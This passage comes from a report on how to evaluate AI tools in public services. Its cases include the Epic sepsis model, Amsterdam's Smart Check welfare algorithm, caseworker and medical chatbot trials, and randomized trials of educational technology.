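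### The Epic sepsis model

Epic built and validated its first sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked the scores the model had given to patients in their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Their study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, covered 38,455 hospitalizations, 7% of which involved sepsis. It found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 or more that Epic had claimed.

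According to Patient Safety Solutions, the model raised an alert for 18% of all patients, but only 12% of the alerts were correct, and it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. At those rates, it would have raised about 180 alerts in every 1,000 hospitalizations, of which about 22 were correct, and missed nearly 50 patients with sepsis.

Much of the gap came from what each side counted as sepsis. Epic had defined it by billing codes, which hospitals use to charge for treatment. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on the order may come too late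 to help.

The Michigan result did not hold everywhere. Outside tests of the first model have produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than tossing a coin, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital could not have known how well the model would perform there without testing it on its own patients.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It can be tuned to each hospital's records, and it replaced the billing codes with a clinical definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, similar to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and it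 beat the old version at every site.

False alarms remained common. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. This share, the PPV, was 20% at the site with the best AUC (0.92) and 26% at a site with an AUC of 0.85. Sepsis was more than three times as common at the second site, so a larger share of its alerts were correct even though the model was worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from a score of 14 out of 100 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

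The new version was already live during the study. Its alerts could have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that are part of the definition of sepsis, which would have made the model look more accurate. Running both versions silently would have avoided this, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in how often sepsis was recorded, which makes a large bias less likely. They did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

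By August 2025, 95 health care organizations were using the new version, but more than 100 still used the original despite its bad results.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers were making that choice, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, so the city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that found a problem. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

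The city took far more care than Michigan had. It chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, limited it to 15 characteristics such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It consulted Deloitte, data protection officials and a council that represented welfare recipients. The council asked the city to stop, arguing that the experiment was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

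Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that more than 50% of these cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city also admitted that the labels were open to interpretation.

In 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This was close to a silent run, and it exposed a serious bias. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then ran the same check on its caseworkers, which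 agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens.

Whether a model is biased can depend on the measure. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first version.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
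| Share of the flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalize the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That is a reasonable choice, but when groups differ in how often they warrant investigation, making a model fairer on one measure generally makes it less fair on another.

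To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others. In the standard method, the weight of a case is the number of cases with the same nationality group and outcome that one would expect if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 past cases were investigation worthy, and 300 of the 1,000 people had a non-Western nationality. One would expect 150 of those 300 to be investigation worthy. If the records show 180, each of them gets a weight of 150/180, or 0.83, and each of the other 120 gets 150/120, or 1.25. The model then learns from data in which both groups have the same weighted rate of investigation-worthy cases.

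After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot, the city said in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model judged applications better than staff and treated almost all groups more equally.

Reweighting can cause harms that are easy to miss, however. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated its use in predicting illness. When the group with more illness was a minority, reweighting raised the model's miss rate for that group by 6 percentage points. About three-quarters of the apparent gain in equality came from serving this group worse, and overall accuracy hardly changed. In Amsterdam, the correction widened a gap between parents and people without children, which the city had not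 examined.

The live pilot ran in spring and summer 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that warranted investigation. The bias also returned, but in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones.

The model probably flagged too many people because it was trained on cases in which more than half of the people warranted investigation, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports argues that a higher threshold would have fixed this. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but that would not account for the bias on gender, which the city had not corrected for.

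Chance may also explain part of the gap. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, the gap would arise by chance about one time in thirty. Lighthouse Reports adds that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker results from the same months to compare with the model's.

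Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but conceded the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with such a bias. The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

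People involved drew different lessons. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, thinks the idea was wrong from the start because a government should not use data on past behavior to judge what its citizens will do. He had also warned that fixing the bias against migrants as a whole could leave a bias against migrant women. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, asked whether the city would have done more good by spending the money on hiring people to talk to residents. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said the city would not use AI to evaluate applicants again.

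Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, objects that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. This is a fair criticism of the decision, but it is not an argument for Smart Check, which did no better than the caseworkers. More testing could not have settled De Zwart's objection, which would stand even if the model had passed every test.

To answer the narrower question of whether the corrected model worked, the city could have run it silently on new applications while caseworkers carried on as before. That would have been better than either stopping or continuing with live decisions, because it would have shown whether the model flagged too many people, and given de Koning his 12 months, without exposing anyone to a needless investigation. It would also have produced more evidence about the caseworkers' own bias. The city has promised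 a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

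## Testing the system with the people who will use it

In Amsterdam's pilot, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening. With many other tools, a person reads the AI's advice and then decides, so the agency also needs to know how that person will respond to the advice. They can accept it when it is wrong, which is called automation bias, or ignore it when it is right, which is called under-reliance.

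Take the invented agency's tool, with its 90% sensitivity and specificity, and treat a flag as advice to refuse and no flag as advice to approve. The tool then gives right advice on 108,000 claims a year and wrong advice on 12,000. Caseworkers without it also make 12,000 wrong decisions, so if they followed every piece of advice, the total would not change. If they accept a share b of the wrong advice and reject a share u of the right advice, they make

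12,000b + 108,000u

wrong decisions. Caseworkers who catch half of the wrong advice and reject 2% of the right advice make 8,160. If they reject 6% of the right advice, they make 12,480, and the agency would have done better without the tool. Each percentage point of under-reliance adds nine times as many errors as a point of automation bias, because right advice is nine times as common. A training course that only makes staff more suspicious could therefore do harm.

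### Building a sandbox trial

A sandbox trial can measure b and u. The agency takes past claims for which experts have established the right answer and randomly decides which ones each caseworker handles with the tool and which without. Comparing each caseworker's results with and without the tool helps because caseworkers differ so much in skill. But they may learn something from the tool and use it on claims they handle without it, which would make the tool's effect look smaller.

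The staff who take part should include new recruits and people who dislike the tool, and they should have to work about as fast as they do in the office. A caseworker who can check every draft on a free afternoon may just press "approve" when 30 claims are waiting. The people who grade letters or sets of questions should not know which versions the AI helped to write.

The trial should also grade the AI's output before staff edit it, to show whether they improve it or make it worse. It must still compare staff with and without the tool. *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare* compared ChatGPT with 581 social workers on 12 anonymized referrals. ChatGPT's predictions beat the average social worker's on 11 of the 12, although the difference was not statistically significant. But none of the social workers used ChatGPT, so the study can't tell a child protection department what would happen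 if it gave them access.

A trial can measure automation bias only if some of the AI's advice is wrong. If a tool errs on 5% of claims, a caseworker who handles 80 claims will see only about four errors. The agency can plant more, because in a sandbox nobody loses a benefit if a caseworker misses one. It should use mistakes the tool made on past cases, in roughly their usual mix. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people agreed with a model's wrong answers 78% of the time and with its right answers 67% of the time. The questions had been chosen because most people get them wrong, so the wrong answers looked more plausible than they usually would.

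Staff who trust a tool may still supervise it poorly. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more were less accurate when its answer was wrong.

Many trials are too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 10% to 8%, as with the good tool in the break-even calculation, the agency needs about 3,200 decisions with the tool and 3,200 without. At 15 minutes a claim, that is a week's work for 40 caseworkers. If the agency chose harder claims, which staff get wrong 30% of the time, and the tool still prevented a fifth of the errors, it would need about 850 decisions with the tool and 850 without. These figures are correct only if decisions are independent, so a trial with only a few caseworkers may need more. A trial on hard claims alone can also make a tool look better than it is, because wrong advice does the most damage on claims that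 staff would have got right.

In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run randomized controlled trials of people using AI. The solutions the paper describes include shared libraries of standard tasks and careful records of which versions the researchers tested. With both, an agency could repeat a trial cheaply when the vendor replaces the model.

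### The Colorado trial

The Colorado trial by Magesh and colleagues had most of these features, though it lacked time pressure and planted errors. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the official who decides the claim, called an adjudicator, sends them follow-up questions. Many adjudicators kept their own lists of questions, which they copied and edited for each claim. In the new tool, one model suggested topics and another drafted the questions. Because the data could not leave the state's secure computing environment, the team used a small open model, Llama 3 8B, though a larger one might have done better. They trained the drafting model on 46,000 examples from the work of experienced adjudicators.

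Eight adjudicators worked through 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs. Each claim went to four of them, two with the tool and two without, and each adjudicator alternated weeks with and without it. They produced 788 drafts. Six senior staff and quality reviewers then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing where either came from, and said which would be better to send. Their 1,598 comparisons also included drafts by the model alone and the questions the agency had originally sent.

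All eight adjudicators called the tool useful. Six said they would use it regularly and two said sometimes, but only half thought it saved time. It cut the average drafting time by 4 seconds, a difference that chance would produce about 80% of the time. The margin of error was probably 30 to 40 seconds either way, so the trial could have missed a modest saving. The tool seemed to help adjudicators finish easy claims faster, but on complex ones they spent the time saved on editing. The questionnaires also grew from an average of 3.8 questions to 4.3, so claimants and employers had slightly more to answer.

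| Drafts compared | Reviewers' preference | Comparisons | Chance of a gap this large if there were no real difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone or original questions | Model 54%, original 31% | 90 | 10% |
| Adjudicator without the tool or original questions | Adjudicator 56%, original 26% | 105 | 0.1% |
| Adjudicator with or without the tool | No clear preference | 750 | 37% |
| Adjudicator with the tool or model alone | Adjudicator with the tool | 202 | Below 0.1% |

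The model appeared to do better than the agency's past work, though 90 comparisons are too few to be sure. Adjudicators without the tool beat the same past work by slightly more, so something about the trial other than the AI had improved the questions.

Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations, each with different implications for an agency deciding whether to buy the tool. First, the agency chose the eight adjudicators, and they may have been more skilled than average, in which case the tool might still help ordinary staff. Second, the trial spared them the usual backlog and put all the facts of a claim on one screen. If that was the reason, the state could improve its questions without AI, by providing a better screen and more staff. Third, the adjudicators may have taken more care because researchers were watching (the Hawthorne effect), in which case the improvement would fade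 when the researchers left.

The researchers conclude that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator under ideal conditions, so it would probably improve quality in practice. That is plausible for an office full of new recruits, but the trial did not test it, and in direct comparisons the reviewers preferred adjudicators working alone to the model alone. The best evidence for the claim comes from two adjudicators who said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed. Their drafts were worse than their colleagues' without the tool, but not with it. However, these were only two people, and the researchers chose them based on their answers to a survey question about the tool. Their improvement is a good reason to run the next trial with new staff.

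Adjudicators used 22% of the model's drafts unchanged and discarded 1% entirely, and the reviewers strongly preferred the edited versions. Magesh and colleagues take this as a sign that staff neither trusted the tool too much nor ignored it. The results do show that staff were paying attention, but without planted errors, we can't tell how often they would have let a seriously misleading question through.

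The tool has since won a national award for AI pilots. *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims*, published by Arnold Ventures, a foundation that helped pay for the work, rightly praises the evaluation but suggests that a tool that "speeds up unemployment decisions" could help other states. The trial measured how long it took to draft questions, not how long claimants waited for a decision, and found no clear time saving even in drafting. An official in another state who read only the foundation's page could easily believe the trial had shown that the tool speeds up decisions.

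### How accurate does a chatbot have to be?

A trial of one model soon goes out of date. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by setting the chatbot's accuracy themselves. They recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for benefits, and gave each 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP. The questions reflected mistakes that federal reviewers find in real cases, and at least two experts had confirmed each answer.

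Thirty-one caseworkers, chosen at random, answered the questions without a chatbot. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The suggestions were real outputs from language models, but the researchers chose how many of the 45 would be wrong, from none to 21.

| Accuracy of the chatbot | Caseworkers | Their average score |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53% to 73% | 26 | 57% |
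| 80% to 93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96% to 100% | 51 | 76% |

Caseworkers did better with a more accurate chatbot, but the gains leveled off once it was about 80% accurate, which Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau". On hard questions, caseworkers who worked alone scored 22% and those with a chatbot that was always right scored 65%, though they would have scored 100% by copying its answers. Caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the accuracy they perceived and the chatbot's actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On average they said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and the researchers found no significant sign that they agreed less with a worse chatbot.

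The researchers also looked at the 35 questions for which they had a wrong suggestion as well as a right one.

| Questions | Score with no suggestion | With a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

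The last column is calculated from the other three. If a chatbot is right a fraction a of the time, caseworkers score a times the "right" figure plus (1 − a) times the "wrong" figure, and they break even when this equals their score with no suggestion. On hard questions, a chatbot that is wrong most of the time can still help, because caseworkers' scores without it are already low and wrong suggestions can't lower them much. On easy questions, it has to be right about 81% of the time to avoid doing harm, though that figure is rough because there were only four easy questions. The pattern is still a good reason to tell staff to consult a chatbot only when they are stuck.

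Real chatbots are close enough to that threshold for it to matter. Nava, whose chatbot inspired the study, had a tool that answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76% when the same questions were open-ended, as a client's would be. It presumably does better on easy questions.

The experiment probably overstates the benefit of a chatbot in an office. The researchers asked caseworkers not to use Google or other tools, so those without the chatbot worked from memory, whereas in a real office they could look up the rule. Nobody had to write a prompt, and experts had picked the most helpful of the correct suggestions. But the experts also picked the most plausible of the incorrect ones, which may exaggerate the harm from a typical error.

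Nava also tried its chatbot in real work, in a 14-week pilot that included 61 caseworkers at six organizations. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports on this pilot and on a randomized trial, apparently the one discussed above. Its headline result is that the chatbot improves accuracy by an average of 40%. The paper doesn't specify whether this is a relative increase, but it presumably is, since a rise of 21 points from 49%, the average in the experiment, is a relative increase of a little over 40%. Reading the figure as 40 percentage points would nearly double the effect.

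The accuracy figure also comes from hypothetical questions. In the pilot, about 65% of the caseworkers with access used the chatbot. They sent an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week, and use declined over time. A tool that caseworkers consult once a week will not change much of the advice they give, however good its answers are. Some pilot results suggested that the chatbot reduced the strain of the work, but too few people answered the final survey to confirm it.

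### When the public uses the system directly

A claimant or patient who uses a chatbot at home has no training and no supervisor. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to act out, such as a sudden severe headache during a night out. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

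Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, they did so 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model. Participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time, significantly less often than the control group. The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time, while participants with a chatbot did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

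Part of the loss came from people leaving out information the model needed, as they did in the opening message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. But the larger drop came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right, compared with 39% of the conditions in participants' final answers, so people were hardly better than chance at picking the good suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

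The score of 94.9% is not a fair estimate of what a chatbot could do for a patient, because doctors had already written up the case. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's own account and such a write-up the "preformulation gap". It cites an older study of 80 outpatients in which, for 66 of them, the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final one, so asking the right questions is a large part of a doctor's work. Benefits claims have the same gap. A claimant who does not know that a cash gift counts as income will not mention it to a chatbot, and a test on complete files would not reveal this.

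Tests without real users did not predict how people would do. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical licensing exam questions, while their users scored below 20% on scenarios about the same conditions. When Bean and colleagues had language models play the patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and had difficulty with different scenarios than real people did.

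Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, using three models that are now far behind the best, and say it is unclear whether newer models will do better with real users. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other recent models. The models did about 6 percentage points better at judging urgency when the messages read like a patient's than when they read like an exam. That is encouraging, but the study re-examined a different paper's results and had no human users, so it does not replicate Bean and colleagues' experiment. A newer model may well ask better questions, which would help with missing information, but people would still have to recognize and follow good advice.

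An agency can test this with its own chatbot and the current model. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, about £2,900 in all, so even a small agency could afford to pay participants for a similar test. The agency should recruit people like its claimants, including those with poor reading skills or little English, who may find a chatbot harder to use than the average online volunteer does.

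Professional training alone does not solve the problem. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial in which access to a language model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although the model did well by itself. Clinicians using Penda's tool in Nairobi did not have to know what to ask, which may be part of why the tool reduced recorded errors.

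### What surveys can establish

Many government evaluations of AI rely on staff surveys, which are a good way to learn which tasks people want help with, what annoys them and whether they would keep using a tool. Britain's Department for Business and Trade (DBT) tested Redbox, a language-model tool it had built for its own staff, from December 2024 to March 2025, and studied its benefits and challenges as well as staff attitudes to AI. When *Redbox@DBT trial* (DBT, 2026) came out on September 28, 2026, another department had already replaced the one that ran the trial. Redbox had also become DBT Assist, which offers tools for particular jobs instead of a blank chat box (DBT, *From Redbox to Assist*, 2026). DBT says that what it learned from users led to this change. That is a sensible use of feedback, but an estimate of Redbox's benefits would now describe a tool that staff no longer have.

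Surveys are much weaker evidence of time saved. According to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*, the evaluators of a trial of AI assistants across the British government warned that staff might have given optimistic estimates, and that savings on different tasks might overlap. Someone who saves 20 minutes on a briefing could report the same 20 minutes under both research and writing.

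The evaluators also did not track individuals from one survey to the next, so the average rating could rise even if nobody's opinion changed. Suppose 50 people rate a tool 4 out of 10 and 50 rate it 8, for an average of 6. If 30 of the dissatisfied people skip the next survey and everyone else gives the same rating as before, the average rises to 6.9.

Even when a tool does save staff time, they may not get more done. The Department for Business and Trade also tested Microsoft's Copilot with 1,000 staff. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that most users saved some time, especially on written work, but other tasks took longer and the department found no evidence of higher productivity.

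An agency can check reported time savings against its own records. If caseworkers who process claims save 56 minutes of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, they should be able to close about 14% more claims. If the number does not rise, the agency should find out why before it counts the saving in a budget. Staff may never have saved the time, or they may have spent it on more careful decisions, which a blind review of their work would show.

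## What trials of educational technology found

Showing that an AI system leaves the public better off takes a field trial, an experiment in the working service with real decisions and real outcomes. Satisfied staff and a good sandbox result are not enough. Few agencies have run a field trial of AI, but researchers have run hundreds of field trials in schools, including several large ones on software. Schools therefore have a long record of what happens when promising technology goes into ordinary use.

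### Sixteen promising products

The No Child Left Behind Act, the federal schools law that ESSA later replaced, ordered a national study of whether educational technology helps students learn. Dynarski, Agodini and colleagues (2007) reported the first-year results in *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products*. The Education Department picked 16 products from 160 submissions. All 16 had some earlier evidence that they worked, and 12 had won or been nominated for awards. Teachers in 132 schools volunteered, and a lottery within each school decided which of the 439 teachers would get a product. The researchers tested 9,424 students in fall 2004 and again the next spring, in first-grade reading, fourth-grade reading, sixth-grade math and algebra.

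Students whose teachers had the software did not score significantly higher in any of the four groups. In first grade, the differences ranged from −0.01 to 0.06 standard deviations. Yet nearly all the teachers who had the software said they would use it again. A school district that relied on a staff survey would have renewed contracts for software with no detectable effect on learning.

The study tested the software under ordinary conditions. Vendors trained the teachers and gave technical support, but teachers could stop using a product. Students spent only about a tenth of their lesson time on it, and some teachers in the comparison group also used other software. Heavier use might have produced larger effects, but a district that bought these products would probably have used them about as much as the schools in the study.

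The study's second report (by Campuzano, Dynarski and colleagues, under the same main title) again found no significant difference in any of the four groups. It also examined ten products individually, and only one, for fourth-grade reading, had a significant positive effect. This is weak evidence for that product, because even if none of the ten had any effect, there would be about a 22% chance of at least one such result.

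### The second year of Cognitive Tutor

The algebra products in the federal study included Cognitive Tutor, which combines a textbook with software that estimates which skills each student has mastered. The RAND Corporation, a research organization, then ran a separate trial of the whole algebra course with a federal grant of $6 million. It randomly assigned 147 schools in seven states to adopt the course or keep their own. Nearly 18,700 high school students and 6,800 middle school students took part over two years, with new students in the second year (Israni, Sales and Pane, 2018, *Mastery Learning in Practice*).

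RAND found no significant difference in the first year, and would have reported that the course did not work if it had stopped there. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale* reports that in the second year, high school students who took the course scored about 0.2 SD higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 58th. The estimate for middle schools was similar but not statistically significant.

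The software's records do not support the obvious explanation for the gain, that teachers had learned to use the software properly. Israni and colleagues found that, in 18 of the high schools that used the course, the median student spent 33 hours on the software in the first year and 24 in the second. In the second year, teachers also more often moved students on before they had mastered a topic, which probably lowered scores. The gain may have come from the classroom lessons. The What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale* (2016) reports that the developer recommended three days a week of lessons with the textbook and two with the software. Because the trial tested the whole course, it cannot show how much the software contributed.

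Products do not always do better in their second year. According to Mathematica's summary of the federal study's second report, teachers' experience with the software was not systematically related to how its effects changed. After a disappointing first year, evaluators therefore have reason to keep measuring without assuming that the benefits will come.

### Ten years of laptops in Peru

The One Laptop per Child program gave schoolchildren in 40 countries their own computers. Peru distributed about 900,000 of them, according to *Will AI in education succeed?* (Olsen and Thomas, 2026). VoxDev's *One Laptop Per Child* describes an early trial there that found no effect on achievement or enrollment after 15 months. Supporters could reasonably reply that 15 months was too short.

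Researchers then followed 531 rural primary schools for ten years. *Laptops in the Long Run* reports no significant effect on academic performance, on the share of students who finished primary or secondary school, or on university enrollment. It also reports some evidence that students in schools with laptops moved up through the grades more slowly. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2012, well before these results, 20 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean had distributed nearly 10 million laptops to public school students.

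Olsen and Thomas blame a lack of electricity, internet access, trained teachers and links to the curriculum. Their explanation is plausible, but the trial compared schools with the laptops to schools without them, so it cannot show which of these factors would have made the difference.

### The same software in and out of class

A product's effect depends on what it replaces. Olsen and Thomas describe a study in the Indian state of Gujarat in which Leigh Linden (2008) tested the same learning software in two ways. Students learned less when it replaced lessons with a teacher, and more when they used it outside school hours in addition to those lessons.

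The effect of a tool is what people gain from it minus what they would have gained from whatever it displaces. If an hour a week on the software raises scores by 0.10 SD over a year, and an hour a week with a teacher raises them by 0.15 SD, then replacing the teacher's hour with software would lower scores by 0.05 SD. Adding an hour of the same software after school would raise them by 0.10 SD.

Mindspark, a program that adapts to each student's level, produced some of the best results in the field. Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019) found that it raised scores in Delhi by 0.37 SD in math and 0.23 SD in Hindi. But students used it after school with a teaching assistant present, so the trial measured the combined effect of the software, the extra time and an adult's attention. A ministry that used Mindspark in ordinary lessons without assistants should not expect the same result.

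### What counts as a large effect

*Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) examined 141 large school trials and found an average effect of 0.06 SD. A few large effects pulled up that average, and the median was 0.03 SD. The paper also reports a Bayes factor for each trial, which compares how likely the results would be if the program worked with how likely they would be if it had no effect. The results favored the program by at least three to one in 23% of the trials, and favored no effect by at least as much in 38%. The other 40% were too imprecise to support either conclusion.

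Large follow-up trials have been similarly disappointing. A US government fund picked 67 programs because earlier studies had found benefits, but only 12 of them (18%) had significant positive effects on a larger scale (Kraft, 2020).

These figures can help an agency choose p, the chance that a tool is good, in the break-even calculation. For a promising product without a large independent trial, a starting value of 20% or 30% would be easier to defend than 80%. That range could be a little too low, because the average trial in the sample of 141 had only a 23% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.06 SD. Most of the programs that failed seem to have been useless rather than harmful, and a useless tool wastes an agency's money without adding 3,600 wrong decisions a year.

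Researchers disagree about what to call an effect of this size. In the 1960s the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed calling 0.2 SD small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, based on a few laboratory experiments, mostly with undergraduates. By that standard, almost nothing in education has more than a small effect. Kraft collected 1,942 results from 747 RCTs of school programs and found a median of 0.10 SD. He proposes calling effects below 0.05 SD small and effects of 0.20 SD or more large. He notes that by fifth grade students improve by at most 0.40 SD a year, and that schools account for only about 40% of that, or 0.16 SD. A program that adds 0.20 SD therefore contributes more than an ordinary year of school.

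Kraft's scale is more realistic, but it only ranks a program against others, many of which had little effect. In a later paper, *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, Kraft (2023) calculates that 36% of the effects in such trials are below 0.05 SD. A program can therefore be "medium" and still not be worth its price. He recommends considering cost too, and treats less than $500 per student as cheap. The algebra software in the federal study cost about $15 per student a year, so even a real gain of 0.03 SD might have justified buying it.

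Rossiter, Evans and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes*. They examined 197 studies of reading in poorer countries and found that reading one more word per minute counted as anything from 0.03 to 0.55 SD, because researchers divide each gain by the spread of scores in their own sample. An effect of 0.03 SD per word implies a spread of about 33 words a minute, while 0.55 SD implies a spread of less than 2, as in a class where hardly anyone can read yet. The same improvement then looks about 18 times larger. Rossiter and colleagues want researchers to report both the effect in SD and what children can now do, but only 23% of the papers they checked did so.

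This also matters outside schools, as the invented agency shows. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome that occurs at a rate r is the square root of r(1 − r), which is 0.30 when 10% of decisions are wrong. A tool that cuts the error rate from 10% to 8% therefore has an effect of 0.02 / 0.30, or about 0.07 SD. That counts as less than small on Cohen's scale and as medium on Kraft's, but the tool would prevent 2,400 wrong decisions a year.

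An effect of 0.20 SD would be a fall in the error rate from 10% to 4%. An agency that planned its trial to detect an effect that large would need only about 280 decisions in each group. But the trial would have only about a one in eight chance of detecting a fall to 8%, so the agency could easily reject a tool that would have spared thousands of people a wrong decision.

### Trials of generative AI

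The November 2026 review by Walker and colleagues covers 52 causal papers on AI in education, most of them on generative AI. Only five of the 42 papers on tools for students come from US primary or secondary schools, and their results vary widely. A few researchers tested students again after some days or weeks, but the review found no evidence yet on whether gains last longer.

| What the AI did | Who took part | Main result |
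|---|---|---|
| Helped students practice math (GPT-4) | About 1,000 high school students in Türkiye | Better practice grades, but students with an unrestricted chatbot did 17% worse on exams without it |
| Gave hints and explanations on a math platform | 6,997 US students in grades 6 to 8, at 20 schools | No overall improvement on a delayed test |
| Guided pairs of students through half of their math lessons (Gemini) | 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8 in Sierra Leone | Math scores 0.258 SD higher after eight weeks |
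| Suggested responses to human tutors during sessions (Tutor CoPilot) | 900 tutors and 1,800 US students | 4 to 14 percentage points more students mastered the topic |
| Helped teachers plan lessons and write materials (GPT-4o) | 193 teachers and 2,816 students in Türkiye | Lower student motivation, no change in average exam scores |

The first trial, by Bastani and colleagues (2025), shows why a tool should not be judged only by what people achieve while using it. Students practiced with GPT-4 in four 90-minute sessions. Those given an unrestricted chatbot earned higher practice grades, but later did worse without it than students who had never had access. A version that used guidance from teachers and withheld answers largely avoided this harm.

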